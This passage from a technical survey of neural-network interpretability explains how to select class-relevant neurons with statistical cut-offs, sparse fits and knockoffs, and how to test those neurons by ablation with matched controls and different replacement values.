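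A significant association can also be very weak. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) simulates randomly connected networks of neurons that receive either a low-frequency or a high-frequency input. Depending on the network, between 14% and 82% of cells responded significantly differently to the two. The paper measures this selectivity by AUROC, the probability that a random input of one kind activates the cell more than a random input of the other kind. AUROC is 0.5 for a cell that doesn't distinguish the two, and on average it differed from 0.5 by only 0.04. With enough inputs, almost any difference becomes significant, so a cut-off should also include a minimum effect size.

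### Controlling the share of false selections

The Bonferroni correction and the shuffled maximum are strict, since they aim to avoid even one false selection. Someone who plans to test the selected neurons by ablation may accept a list in which, say, 5% are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this share, the false discovery rate:

1. Compute a p-value for each of the m neurons and sort them from smallest to largest.
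2. Find the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most 0.05 · i/m.
3. Select the i neurons with the smallest p-values.

If 20 of 4,096 neurons have a very strong link to the class and the rest have normally distributed noise scores, the cut-off is about 3.5 standard deviations and the procedure selects about 21 neurons, one of them a false positive. With 200 strongly linked neurons, the cut-off falls to about 2.8 and the procedure selects about 210, including ten false positives. If no neuron is linked to the class, it selects none about 95% of the time. The number selected therefore depends on the evidence, whereas a fixed percentile always selects the same number of neurons.

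The guarantee requires valid p-values, so it can fail if the null distribution is wrong. It also assumes that the scores are independent or have a suitable kind of positive correlation. A more cautious version allows any dependence between scores, but divides the 5% by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/4,096, which is about 8.9. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) instead controls the false discovery rate among thousands of autoencoder features with knockoffs, a method that compares each feature with an artificial copy.

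### Selecting again on resampled data

A neuron that belongs on the list should be selected again when the researcher uses different inputs. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the stability of neuron labels with the bootstrap, which draws new datasets of the same size from the original one, with replacement. They ran a labelling method on 100 such datasets for each neuron they studied in the image classifier ResNet-50, then collected the most frequent labels until these covered at least 95 of the 100 runs. A short list of labels means the description is stable. NetDissect, which compares activations with marked regions of images, gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text.

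These experiments fix the neuron and vary the concept, so they don't measure whether the same neurons would be selected for a given class. One could easily adapt the method to measure this by fixing the class, rerunning the selection on each resample and recording how often each neuron is selected.

Some of their theory also carries over. They derive bounds on how far a score measured on a sample can be from its true value. For AUROC, the bound is

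√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

where n is the number of inputs, ρ is the share that belong to the class and δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. With 50,000 images and δ = 5%, the bound is 0.012 for a class that makes up half of the images, but 0.19 for one of 1,000 equal classes, which has only 50 images. Typical errors are smaller than this worst case. For a neuron unrelated to the class, the standard deviation is about 0.04. Even so, the best of 4,096 unrelated neurons would have an AUROC of about 0.65, and a different neuron would probably come first on new images.

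Repeated selection can also limit the number of false selections. In stability selection (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2010), a researcher applies the rule to many random halves of the data and keeps the neurons selected in at least a fraction π of the halves. If each half yields q of m neurons on average, the expected number of false selections is at most q²/((2π − 1)m). For a 1% quota on 4,096 neurons, q is 41, and with π = 0.9 the bound is about 0.5. The bound assumes that all unrelated neurons are equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful when some vary far more than others.

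Resamples of one dataset also share that dataset's peculiarities. Yan and colleagues' guarantee for their label lists treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all draw on the same images. Zhou's lists of emotion neurons show the risk, since they agreed far better between resamples than between separate parts of the data. Separate datasets are therefore a better test, though they can't correct a bad score.

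## Selecting a sparse set by fitting a model

The scores in the previous sections mostly measure one neuron at a time, so they can miss neurons that matter only in combination. Suppose one neuron's activation is the sum of a class signal and the image's brightness, while a second responds only to brightness. If brightness is unrelated to the class, the second neuron has the same mean for every class, and every contrast score for it is zero. Yet subtracting its activation from the first neuron's leaves only the class signal. A model that predicts the class from both neurons would do this by giving them weights of 1 and −1.

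Sparse selection fits such a model to all the neurons at once and limits the weights so that most of them are exactly zero. The neurons with non-zero weights form the list. The strength of the limit, rather than a cut-off, controls how many neurons are listed.

### The µ-lasso procedure

Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, used this approach to find the channels that matter for each class in an image classifier. The lasso is a linear regression that limits the sum of the absolute weights, and µ is the limit. The procedure has six steps:

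1. Pass every training image through the network. For each channel, compute the L2 norm of its map, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values.
2. Within each layer, divide the norms by their sum, so that wide and narrow layers are on a similar footing. Norms of 6, 3 and 1 become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
3. Join the results from all layers, except those closest to the output, into one descriptor per image. With m channels and N images, the descriptors form an m × N matrix X.
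4. Write each image's label as a list with a 1 for its class and a 0 for every other class (a one-hot label). With C classes, these lists form a C × N matrix L.
5. Find the weights W, with one column w_j per class, that minimise ‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖², subject to Σᵢ |w_ij| ≤ µ for every class j.
6. For each class, select the channels with non-zero weights.

A larger µ selects more channels. Oramas and colleagues set µ to 10 for all four of their image datasets and selected 46 to 248 channels per dataset.

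A class's fitted score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the descriptor, so the limit on the weights keeps the score from exceeding µ times the largest of those numbers. With µ = 10, the score can reach the target of 1 only if some channel supplies at least 10% of its layer's total, whereas the average share in a layer of 512 channels is 0.2%. The fit therefore favours channels with large activations. Step 2 corrects for the scale of a whole layer but not for the arbitrary scale of a single ReLU neuron. The published equation also has no constant term, so a channel that is equally active on every image could receive a weight only because it serves as one.

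Accuracy fell more when Oramas and colleagues set the selected channels to zero than when they removed random channels from the same layers. They measured accuracy over all classes together, so removing channels that the network needs for every class would also have produced this result.

Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, in *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, later tested the procedure class by class on ImageNet, restricted to the last convolutional layer. In VGG-16, removing an average of 5.4 selected channels lowered accuracy on the class from 71.6% to 50.5%, while removing ten random channels left it at 71.4%. In ResNet-50, removing the selected channels lowered accuracy only from 76.1% to 69.7%. Their own method, which selects channels that are often active together in the important parts of a picture, lowered accuracy more in both networks, but it removed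 about ten channels, and the µ-lasso selection had a larger effect per channel. The random channels were not matched for activation, so part of the difference may only reflect how active the selected channels are.

The same selection can be used to detect adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas (2020), in *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks*, used a slightly different normalisation and measured how far each image's activations lay from the centre of a class. On the selected neurons, altered images lay close to the class the network mistook them for. Distances computed from random neurons separated neither the altered images nor the classes. This supports the claim that the selected neurons carry class information, but it doesn't establish that the network relies on them.

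### Penalties and duplicate neurons

Sparse probes use the same idea, usually on one layer at a time. An L1 probe is a linear classifier trained to minimise its prediction error plus λ Σ|wᵢ|, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising the sum of absolute weights is equivalent to limiting it, as µ-lasso does. The penalty produces exact zeros because the first small step away from zero adds as much penalty as any later step of the same size, so a neuron gets a weight only if it improves the fit by more than the added penalty. An elastic-net probe adds a second penalty, proportional to Σwᵢ². One practical drawback of sparse probes, according to Knauer and Rodner, is that they require training an extra model, which takes a lot of computation.

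A more serious problem arises when two neurons carry the same signal. If their activations are identical, the prediction depends only on the sum of their weights. When that sum has to be 1, the penalties are:

| Weights of the two neurons | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

The L1 penalty is the same in all three cases, so it does not favour either neuron or keeping both. The squared penalty is lowest when the weight is split equally between them.

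Duplicate neurons in real networks are rarely exact copies, so sampling noise can determine whether the lasso keeps both. For example, two neurons might have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and a true correlation of 0.8 each with the class score. If the penalty is half as strong as the one that would remove both neurons, the lasso drops one whenever their measured correlations with the class score differ by more than about 0.004. With normally distributed data and samples of 100 images, this happens about 64% of the time, and each neuron is equally likely to be dropped. With 1,000 images it happens only about 13% of the time, but the rate returns to 64% if the neurons have a correlation of 0.999 with each other. An elastic net with even a modest squared penalty would usually keep both neurons, with nearly equal weights.

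A neuron's absence from a lasso list is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't matter. An ablation test can't resolve the question either if the listed neuron has a duplicate, as was the case in the BERT text detector.

The sparsity can come from the penalty. If all 2,048 neurons in a layer carried the class signal equally well, each with some noise of its own, a lasso with a strong enough penalty would still return a short list. To check, a researcher can weaken the penalty step by step. If the fit on new images keeps improving as hundreds of neurons enter, the class signal isn't confined to the first few neurons.

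*Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (2017) used the lasso to look for a few features that would reproduce a network's predictions for ten categories of scene photographs, but the lasso's predictions were poor at every penalty setting that left only a few features. A short list was nearly sufficient for ski resorts in the experiment by Bau and colleagues, but telling one class from the rest is easier than reproducing a network's predictions.

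### Neurons that only the probe uses

A probe can select a neuron that the network does not use. Suppose two neurons both respond to dogs, the second with less noise, but the network computes its dog score from the first alone. A probe trained to recognise dogs would give most or all of the weight to the second neuron, yet ablating that neuron would not change the dog score. The brightness example has the same problem, because a probe that subtracts one neuron from another is not evidence that the network does so.

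Training the probe on the network's outputs instead of the true labels makes its target more relevant, but doesn't solve the problem. The second neuron still predicts the dog score well because it responds to the same pictures.

A learned mask avoids this by running the network itself. The researcher freezes all the weights, multiplies each neuron's activation aᵢ by an adjustable gate gᵢ ≥ 0, and looks for gates that minimise

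(difference between the gated and the original output) + γ Σ gᵢ

where γ sets how strongly the penalty pushes gates towards zero. The gate of an ignored neuron has no effect on the output, so the penalty closes it. Duplicates remain a problem. If either of two neurons is enough to bring the class score to its maximum, closing one gate saves on the penalty and leaves the output unchanged.

### Are the pathways found by pruning critical?

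A mask shows that the remaining neurons are sufficient to produce the output when the others are removed, but they may not be the neurons that produced it in the intact network. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) investigated this difference in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*. They studied "pathways", sets of neurons that preserve the network's response to a single image.

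They looked for dead neurons, meaning neurons whose activation on the image is zero in the intact network. A dead neuron passes nothing on to the next layer, so it can't have contributed to the response. But it can become active when a mask removes other neurons. For example, a neuron that receives 2 from one input and −5 from another has a sum of −3, so its activation is zero. If a mask removes the second input, its activation becomes 2. The neuron can then help restore the output, even though it was inactive when the intact network classified the image.

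To show how far this can go, Khakzar and colleagues built a deliberately perverse pruning algorithm. It repeatedly removes the active neuron with the smallest estimated effect on the response, but never removes a dead one. They also tested distillation guided routing, a learned-mask method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2018. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they used each method to select 10% of the neurons in VGG-16 and counted how many had originally been dead:

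- With the perverse algorithm, about 69%.
- With the learned mask, about 8% when all gates started at 1. With random starting gates, the pathways drifted further from the originally active neurons.

The algorithm's design favours dead neurons, so the 69% shows what the pruning objective allows rather than what usually happens. The learned mask gives the fairer estimate, but it depended on the starting gates even though the objective was the same both times, which is a reason for caution.

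In another test, Khakzar and colleagues restricted the network to 2% of its neurons and generated images that maximised its response for the class "fig". The images from the pruning pathways resembled noise, except for the one from the learned mask whose gates started at 1.

They instead select neurons by contribution, measured as either activation times gradient or integrated gradients from a zero baseline. Both scores are zero for a dead neuron, so these pathways avoid dead neurons by construction, and the count above is not evidence for them. The generated pictures are better evidence because they showed recognisable figs.

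Khakzar and colleagues also used the contribution-based pathways to find important pixels, removed those pixels from the training images and retrained the network. Accuracy fell more than when they chose pixels by applying the same scores directly to the input, and about as much as with Grad-CAM, a standard method for locating the important parts of an image. This result supports scoring neurons by contribution, but they didn't test the pathways found by pruning, so the two approaches can't be compared on this measure.

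Each of these pathways is specific to a single image. A single mask for a whole class has to work on hundreds of images, which probably makes such accidents rarer. A researcher can easily check this by counting how many of the selected neurons are normally silent on the class.

### Knockoffs as built-in controls

None of these fits comes with an estimate of how many of the selected neurons are false positives. *NeuCEPT* obtains one with knockoffs, a statistical method by Candès and colleagues that compares every neuron with an artificial copy. The paper looks for the Markov blanket of a class's output score, which is the smallest set of neurons in a layer whose activations contain all the layer's information about that score.

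The selection works as follows:

1. Generate a knockoff for every neuron without looking at the output. The knockoffs must have the same correlations with one another as the real neurons, and swapping any neuron with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution unchanged.
2. Measure the importance of all neurons and knockoffs for the output, for example by the size of their weights in a lasso fit to both.
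3. For each neuron j, subtract the knockoff's importance from the neuron's own to get W_j. If the neuron is irrelevant, W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of neurons with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of neurons with W_j ≥ t) is at most q. Select the neurons with W_j ≥ t.

The number of neurons that score below their knockoffs provides an estimate of how many irrelevant neurons score above theirs by chance. If 40 neurons have a W of at least 0.3 and three have a W of −0.3 or lower, the estimated false share is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%. The procedure keeps the expected false share (the false discovery rate) at or below q, so the precision is at least 1 − q on average. Unlike a quota, it can select no neurons.

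The added 1 in the formula prevents the procedure from selecting only a few neurons. Even with no losing neurons, the ratio is 1 divided by the number selected, so with q = 10% the procedure selects either at least ten neurons or none. A precision of 98% raises the minimum to 50. If a class depended on only four neurons, neither setting could return exactly those four.

*NeuCEPT* defines the critical neurons of a layer as those that determine the critical neurons of the next layer, and so on up to the output. Finding them layer by layer is impractical, so the paper searches each layer for the Markov blanket of the final output instead. It proves that this blanket lies within the layer's critical set, so the search keeps the same precision. The search may still miss many critical neurons, because the guarantee doesn't limit how many it misses.

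In theory, this approach also excludes neurons that the network ignores. In a network without connections that skip layers, the output depends on the picture only through the layer's activations. So if a neuron helps predict the output even when all the others' activations are known, later layers must be using it. The argument fails if the researcher averages each channel over positions, because averaging discards information that the output depends on.

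The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The joint distribution of the activations is known. In practice, it has to come from the data. *NeuCEPT* offers no proof that the guarantee survives this, but cites tests by Candès and colleagues in which the false discovery rate rarely exceeded its limit. ReLU activations may be harder to imitate than most data, since many of them are exactly zero.
- The Markov blanket is unique. Two identical neurons violate this, because either one makes the other redundant.
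- The neurons are not too highly correlated. Strong correlations don't increase the false share, but they make the procedure miss relevant neurons. The usual remedy is to group similar neurons and test one representative of each group, and the result then applies to groups.

The choice of images also limits what the method can find. *NeuCEPT* uses only inputs from the class under study, so it selects neurons that explain why the class score varies within that class. A neuron that is equally active on every goldfish image can't explain this variation, even if the network needs it to recognise goldfish.

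To test the method, *NeuCEPT* built a known mechanism into networks. It trained a small network, LeNet, to recognise the ten handwritten digits in MNIST, then trained it further to classify them only as even or odd. This network should still distinguish the five even digits internally. A second network was trained only to classify digits as even or odd from the start. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures, *NeuCEPT* trained a version of VGG on the ten original classes, then froze its early layers to preserve what it had learned and trained it to distinguish only "animal" and "object".

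The test then clustered the images of one class, such as "even", by the activations of the selected neurons, and measured how much uncertainty about the original label remained within each cluster. For five equally common digits, the uncertainty is 2.32 bits if the clusters are unrelated to the digits and 0 if the clusters match the digits perfectly.

On MNIST, the uncertainty for the ten top-ranked neurons was lowest with five clusters, the number of even digits. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar, but the number of clusters was less clear. The selected neurons also consistently distinguished the planted networks from the ordinary ones, whereas neurons chosen by four attribution methods did not in some layers.

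These results show that the selected neurons carry the planted information, but it is less certain whether the network still uses it, because a network could encode individual digits without needing that information to tell even from odd. A comparison with randomly chosen neurons would have been useful, since the planted information may be spread across the whole layer.

The experiments also don't test the precision guarantee, because nobody knows the true Markov blanket in these networks. The required precision was between 0.9 and 0.98 for LeNet and between 0.4 and 0.8 for CIFAR-10. At 0.4, more than half of the selected neurons could be false. Because the knockoffs are random, the experiments combined 50 runs for stability and then often kept only the top-ranked neurons. The guarantee covers the full list from a single run, so it doesn't automatically extend to these shorter lists.

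### Neurons whose joint state defines a concept

A linear fit adds up the neurons' separate contributions, but a concept can also depend on the combination of neurons that are on. Suppose a class is present exactly when one of two neurons is on and the other is off. If all four on/off combinations are equally common, each neuron is on for half of the class's images and half of the other images, so neither a contrast score nor a linear probe would identify either neuron as relevant.

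Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, look for sets of neurons whose joint state defines a concept. Their method starts from one image and needs no labels:

1. Record whether each neuron is on (activation above zero) or off for every image.
2. Find the images whose on/off patterns differ from the starting image's in the fewest neurons. Five to ten images, including the starting one, form the positive set, and all the others form the negative set.
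3. Consider only neurons that are in the same state for the whole positive set. Select the 9 to 15 whose frequency of being on differs most between the two sets. These are the principal neurons.
4. Collect every image for which all the principal neurons are in the same state as for the starting image. Chang and colleagues call this set of activations a Relaxed Decision Region.

In the example with two neurons, an image with the first neuron on and the second off would have neighbours in the same state. Both neurons would stand out, and the region would contain the half of the class with this pattern.

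*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* explains why an intermediate number of neurons can be useful. A single neuron may be on for several unrelated concepts, while the pattern across all neurons may match very few inputs. The paper defines a concept by a chosen set of neurons that must all be on, and ignores the rest. If three neurons are each independently on for 10% of images, all three are on together for 0.1%. Relaxed Decision Regions can also require a neuron to be off.

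Chang and colleagues tested whether the regions capture real subclasses. They trained three networks only to tell cats from dogs. They then built regions around 50 random pictures and measured the share of images in each region that showed the same breed as the starting picture. They compared regions of equal size from several methods, including concept activation vectors, which represent a concept as a direction in activation space. The dataset has 37 breeds, so random groups would score about 0.03.

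| Method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relaxed Decision Region | 0.351 | 0.408 | 0.346 |
| Nearest images by on/off pattern | 0.303 | 0.328 | 0.329 |
| Nearest images by ordinary distance | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.275 |
| Concept activation vector | 0.314 | 0.387 | 0.323 |

The regions did best in all three networks, but most of the gain over ordinary distance came from comparing on/off patterns. Selecting principal neurons added between 0.02 and 0.08.

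Chang and colleagues prove that picking neurons greedily gives the best possible set for their objective, because the objective adds up a separate score for each neuron. Selection therefore ranks neurons individually, and only the region depends on their joint state. As a result, duplicates cause the opposite problem from the one they cause in the lasso. Ten identical neurons would all get the same high score and could fill the list, yet together they would define the same region as any one of them.

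The method can also suggest why a network made a mistake. When a network labelled a French bulldog as a Saluki, a long-legged breed, Chang and colleagues used pictures of French bulldogs as the negative set. They attributed the error to long legs, based on the images in the resulting region and where the principal neurons were active. This is a hypothesis about what the network used, and ablating those neurons could test it.

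## Testing the selected neurons by ablation

Scores, cut-offs and sparse fits all produce candidates. To find out whether the network relies on them, a researcher has to switch them off and see what breaks. A full test has six steps:

1. Split the images into two parts and select neurons using only the first. A neuron can rank high partly because of quirks in the images used to rank it.
2. On the second part, record the intact network's accuracy for each class.
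3. Ablate the selected neurons and measure accuracy again, for the target class and for every other class.
4. Do the same with many matched random controls.
5. Repeat with fewer and with more neurons.
6. Reverse the test by keeping the selected neurons and ablating the rest of the layer. Keeping a random set of the same size is the control here.

Here is an invented example of steps 2 to 4:

| | Accuracy on the target class | Average accuracy on the other classes |
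| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact network | 90% | 88% |
| Selected neurons ablated | 60% | 85% |
| Matched control ablated | 87% | 86% |

Ablating the selected neurons lowers the target class's score by 30 points and the other classes' scores by 3. Ablating the control lowers them by 3 and 2 points, respectively. The class-specific effect beyond control is therefore (30 − 3) − (3 − 2) = 26 points.

The control is needed because some classes lose accuracy easily, whichever neurons are ablated. If ablating random neurons had cut accuracy on the target class to 70%, the result would be (30 − 20) − (3 − 2) = 9 points, even though ablating the selected neurons lowered accuracy as much as before. Sampling error also affects the result, since an accuracy of 60% measured on 100 test images of the target class has a standard error of about 5 points.

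Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, followed a similar procedure with language models, using 1,000 examples of each task for selection and 200 others for testing. They measure necessity as the accuracy with the control ablated minus the accuracy with the selected units ablated, divided by the intact accuracy. In the invented example, that is (87 − 60)/90 = 0.30. This measure doesn't include the other classes, so they measure specificity separately.

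### What a control has to match

Random neurons from anywhere in the network make a weak comparison if the selected ones come mostly from late layers or have unusually large activations. Li and Subramani match the number and type of units. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identifies a small set of "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse, and compares them with more alternatives. Removing random neurons from the same modules did only limited damage. Removing an equal number of neurons with the largest weights did more damage but did not cause a similar collapse. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random ablation had to remove nearly 10% of all neurons before accuracy on all four benchmarks fell to zero.

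A single random set is also not enough, because random sets can differ greatly in the damage they do. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, looked for neurons that respond to Python constructs such as "for" and "try" in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. For each of 16 constructs, Wilam zeroed the 5% of neurons with the strongest response and compared the result with zeroing each of 200 random sets of the same size. At the end of the main training run, zeroing the selected neurons raised the model's prediction loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than the random sets did on average, and the increase was above the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs.

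A few random sets did much more damage than the rest, perhaps because they happened to include neurons that the model needs for everything. Wilam therefore compared the selected sets with the average random set and counted constructs, rather than measuring the difference in standard deviations. For the "for" loop, the selected neurons were also concentrated among those that respond to many constructs. The random sets were matched for size but not for this concentration, so some of the extra loss may be general damage.

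The control can sometimes come from the same input. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a model that fills in Sudoku puzzles, using 1,000 boards with two cells that each allowed only one digit. Replacing the activation of the neuron or neurons tied to one cell with the average activation lowered the probability of that cell's correct digit by 0.59, while the other cell's score rose slightly. Since both measurements come from the same run on the same board, general damage to the network can't explain the difference.

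Amplifying the selected neurons also helps to test their role. *OrthoEraser* (2026) suppresses neurons to stop a generative model from producing sensitive content. A detector found 646 instances of such content in the intact model's output, 598 when random neurons were suppressed and 5 when the selected neurons were suppressed. Amplifying the selected neurons raised the count to 691.

### What to put in place of the activation

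The value that replaces an activation can matter as much as the choice of neuron. Besides zero ablation and mean ablation, two options are common:

- Resampling uses the neuron's activation on a different input.
- Peak ablation uses the neuron's most common activation. The researcher sorts the activations into narrow bins and takes the midpoint of the fullest one.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion removes the information the neuron carried about the input, and only this kind of damage measures the neuron's importance. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the network treat the image as a different one or put later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

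Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a way to see how far a replacement goes. Take two inputs from opposite classes, on which the neuron has activations a and a′. Replacing a with v corresponds to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2.

The dose is +1 if nothing changes, 0 at the midpoint and −1 if the neuron takes its value for the opposite class. In the earlier table of class means, neuron A has a mean of 9.0 for ski resorts and 0.5 for hangars. Zeroing it on a ski resort gives a dose of about −1.1, so the neuron behaves much as it would on a hangar. Neuron D has means of 1,003 and 996, and zeroing it gives a dose of about −286, so the damage has almost nothing to do with the difference between ski resorts and hangars.

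Li and Janson propose replacing the activation with the constant that does the least damage, which they find by gradient descent. No method that picks a value without using the input can do less damage on average, because such a method amounts to drawing a constant at random, and the average damage over constants can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Any damage such a method does beyond that of the best constant must therefore come from spoofing.

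They compared the methods on a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, substituting the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage measured with the usual methods was therefore spoofing. However, the components were whole attention heads and layers, and replacing a single neuron may disturb the network less.

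Both the mean and the best constant depend on which inputs the researcher uses to compute them. If neuron A's activation is close to 9.0 on every ski resort, then its mean and best constant over ski resorts are both about 9.0. Replacing the activation with that value leaves the class signal in place, so the neuron wrongly appears unimportant. The inputs should therefore cover all the classes.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama introduced peak ablation in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They assume that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that moving the activation away from this default adds noise. They ablated randomly chosen neurons from the attention layers of three language models and one image classifier, ViT. The table shows accuracy, in percent, after they removed half of these neurons. For resampling, the table gives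 the best result among the variants they tried.

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (intact) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampled | 29.9 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation was best in the three language models, but only by a small margin. In ViT, the differences between peak, mean and zero ablation were well within the variation between random choices of neurons. Zero ablation gave the highest accuracy in both RoBERTa and ViT with 90% of the neurons removed.

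Most of the neurons in this experiment had activations spread symmetrically around zero, so the peak, the mean and zero were nearly the same value. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on most images has its peak at zero but a positive mean, so peak ablation of such a neuron is usually the same as zero ablation. The poor result for resampling also has limited relevance, because the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels. Activations from another real photograph would probably do less harm.

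*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the usual argument for resampling activations from real inputs, which is that zeros and means can take a model too far from activations that actually occur. But *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) used zero ablation because mean ablation gave more variable results.

No replacement value is best in every case, so a finding is more convincing if it holds for several. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to each of several task domains, then replaced their activations with zeros, means or activations from counterfactual inputs. With all three, each domain depended more on its own neurons than on those of other domains.

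### When ablation has no effect

Ablating one neuron at a time can miss duplicates, as the earlier example of min(1, a₁ + a₂) showed. The table compares a class signal of max(a, b), where either neuron is enough, with min(a, b), where both are necessary. Both activations equal 1 on pictures of the class, and ablating a neuron sets its activation to zero.

| Signal | Ablate a | Ablate b | Ablate both | Start with both off and restore a |
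| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| min(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes these cases as OR and AND gates. Ablating one neuron at a time finds both parts of an AND gate but neither part of an OR gate, and restoring one neuron at a time does the reverse. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore recommends combining ablation and restoration.

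The two activations are rarely equal. If a is 1 and b is 0.7, ablating a lowers the signal only to 0.7. Ablating b changes nothing, so b appears irrelevant even though it could supply 70% of the signal alone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) also describes cases in which one component becomes active only when another fails. Ablation detects such a backup only if the main component is already off.

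Ablating groups of neurons can reveal such duplicates, but a list of 20 neurons contains 190 pairs and more than a million subsets, so testing every subset is practical only for very short lists. If a duplicate lies outside the list, even ablating the whole list may have no effect. Step 6 can reveal this, because the selected neurons will still support the class when the researcher ablates the rest of the layer.

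A network can also appear to repair itself after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed an attention layer from the middle of a language model, later layers offset about 70% of the resulting drop in the predicted word's score.

Ahmad and colleagues found what they call counterweights, which partly cancel a signal even in the intact model. They argue that these, rather than a reaction to the ablation, explain much of this repair. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to a class score and a counterweight subtracts 40% of whatever the neuron adds, for a net contribution of 6. Ablating the neuron removes both the 10 and the −4, so the score falls by 6, and it looks as if something made up for the other 4.

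To test this explanation, researchers had four language models judge statements as true or false, and identified the one or two neurons in each model that most affected the judgment. They then varied the dose on those neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and directions. For 68 of them, the contribution changed in proportion to the dose, and 52 of these were counterweights. A component that switched on only when the signal disappeared would have produced a sudden jump instead of a straight line. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ fairly well. The evidence comes mainly from one simple task, and the relationship is linear only within the range of natural activations.

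Ablating the neurons that Li and Subramani selected for the name-completion task had no effect on accuracy. They considered only neurons outside the attention layers, but earlier work traced GPT-2 Small's performance on this task to attention heads. The lack of effect may therefore mean only that the important units weren't among the candidates.

### When the neurons also serve other classes

Ablating neurons that the network needs for many classes can also cause a large drop in performance on the target class. This was obvious in Audio Flamingo 3, where ablating the neurons selected for one emotion hurt performance on the other emotions just as much.

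Averaging over the other classes can hide large losses in a few of them. In a network with 1,000 classes, for example, ablating a neuron that detects fur might make ten dog breeds lose 30 points each and affect nothing else. If one breed is the target, the other nine lose 270 points in total, but the average loss over the 999 other classes is only 0.27 points. If the control does no damage, the class-specific effect is 29.7 points, even though the neuron is equally important to ten classes. The losses for the worst-affected classes should therefore appear alongside the average.

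Li and Subramani instead test specificity by keeping the task fixed. They compare the damage from ablating the units selected for that task with the average damage from ablating the units selected for each of the other five. A fragile task can't distort this comparison because the task doesn't change, although the sets of units may differ in size.

For attention heads and whole layers, the difference was 0.7 or 5.4 points, depending on the attribution method. For single neurons, it was 29.4 or 26.8 points. The heads and layers passed the comparison with random controls for most tasks, so without the cross-task test they would have seemed specific to the task.

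The neuron lists had another weakness: they left out most of the neurons that ranked highly on individual examples. Each list contained the neurons that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of a task's examples. Such a list was specific to the task, but it typically covered only about 4% of the top-ranked neurons for any one example.

### Suppressing a range instead of a whole neuron

If a neuron serves several classes, an alternative is to suppress only the activations typical of one class. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, call their version NeuronLens. It works in four steps:

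1. Rank the neurons in the layer before the output by their average absolute activation on the class, and select the top 30% or 50%.
2. For each selected neuron, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its activations on the class.
3. Assign the range from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ to the class.
4. On new inputs, set a selected neuron to zero only when its activation falls inside the range.

They compared this with zeroing the same neurons on every input, using texts from four news categories (AG-News) and 14 encyclopedia categories (DBPedia-14). The table shows the average drop in accuracy across target classes, in percentage points.

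| Model and dataset | Target, whole neuron | Target, range | Other classes, whole neuron | Other classes, range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

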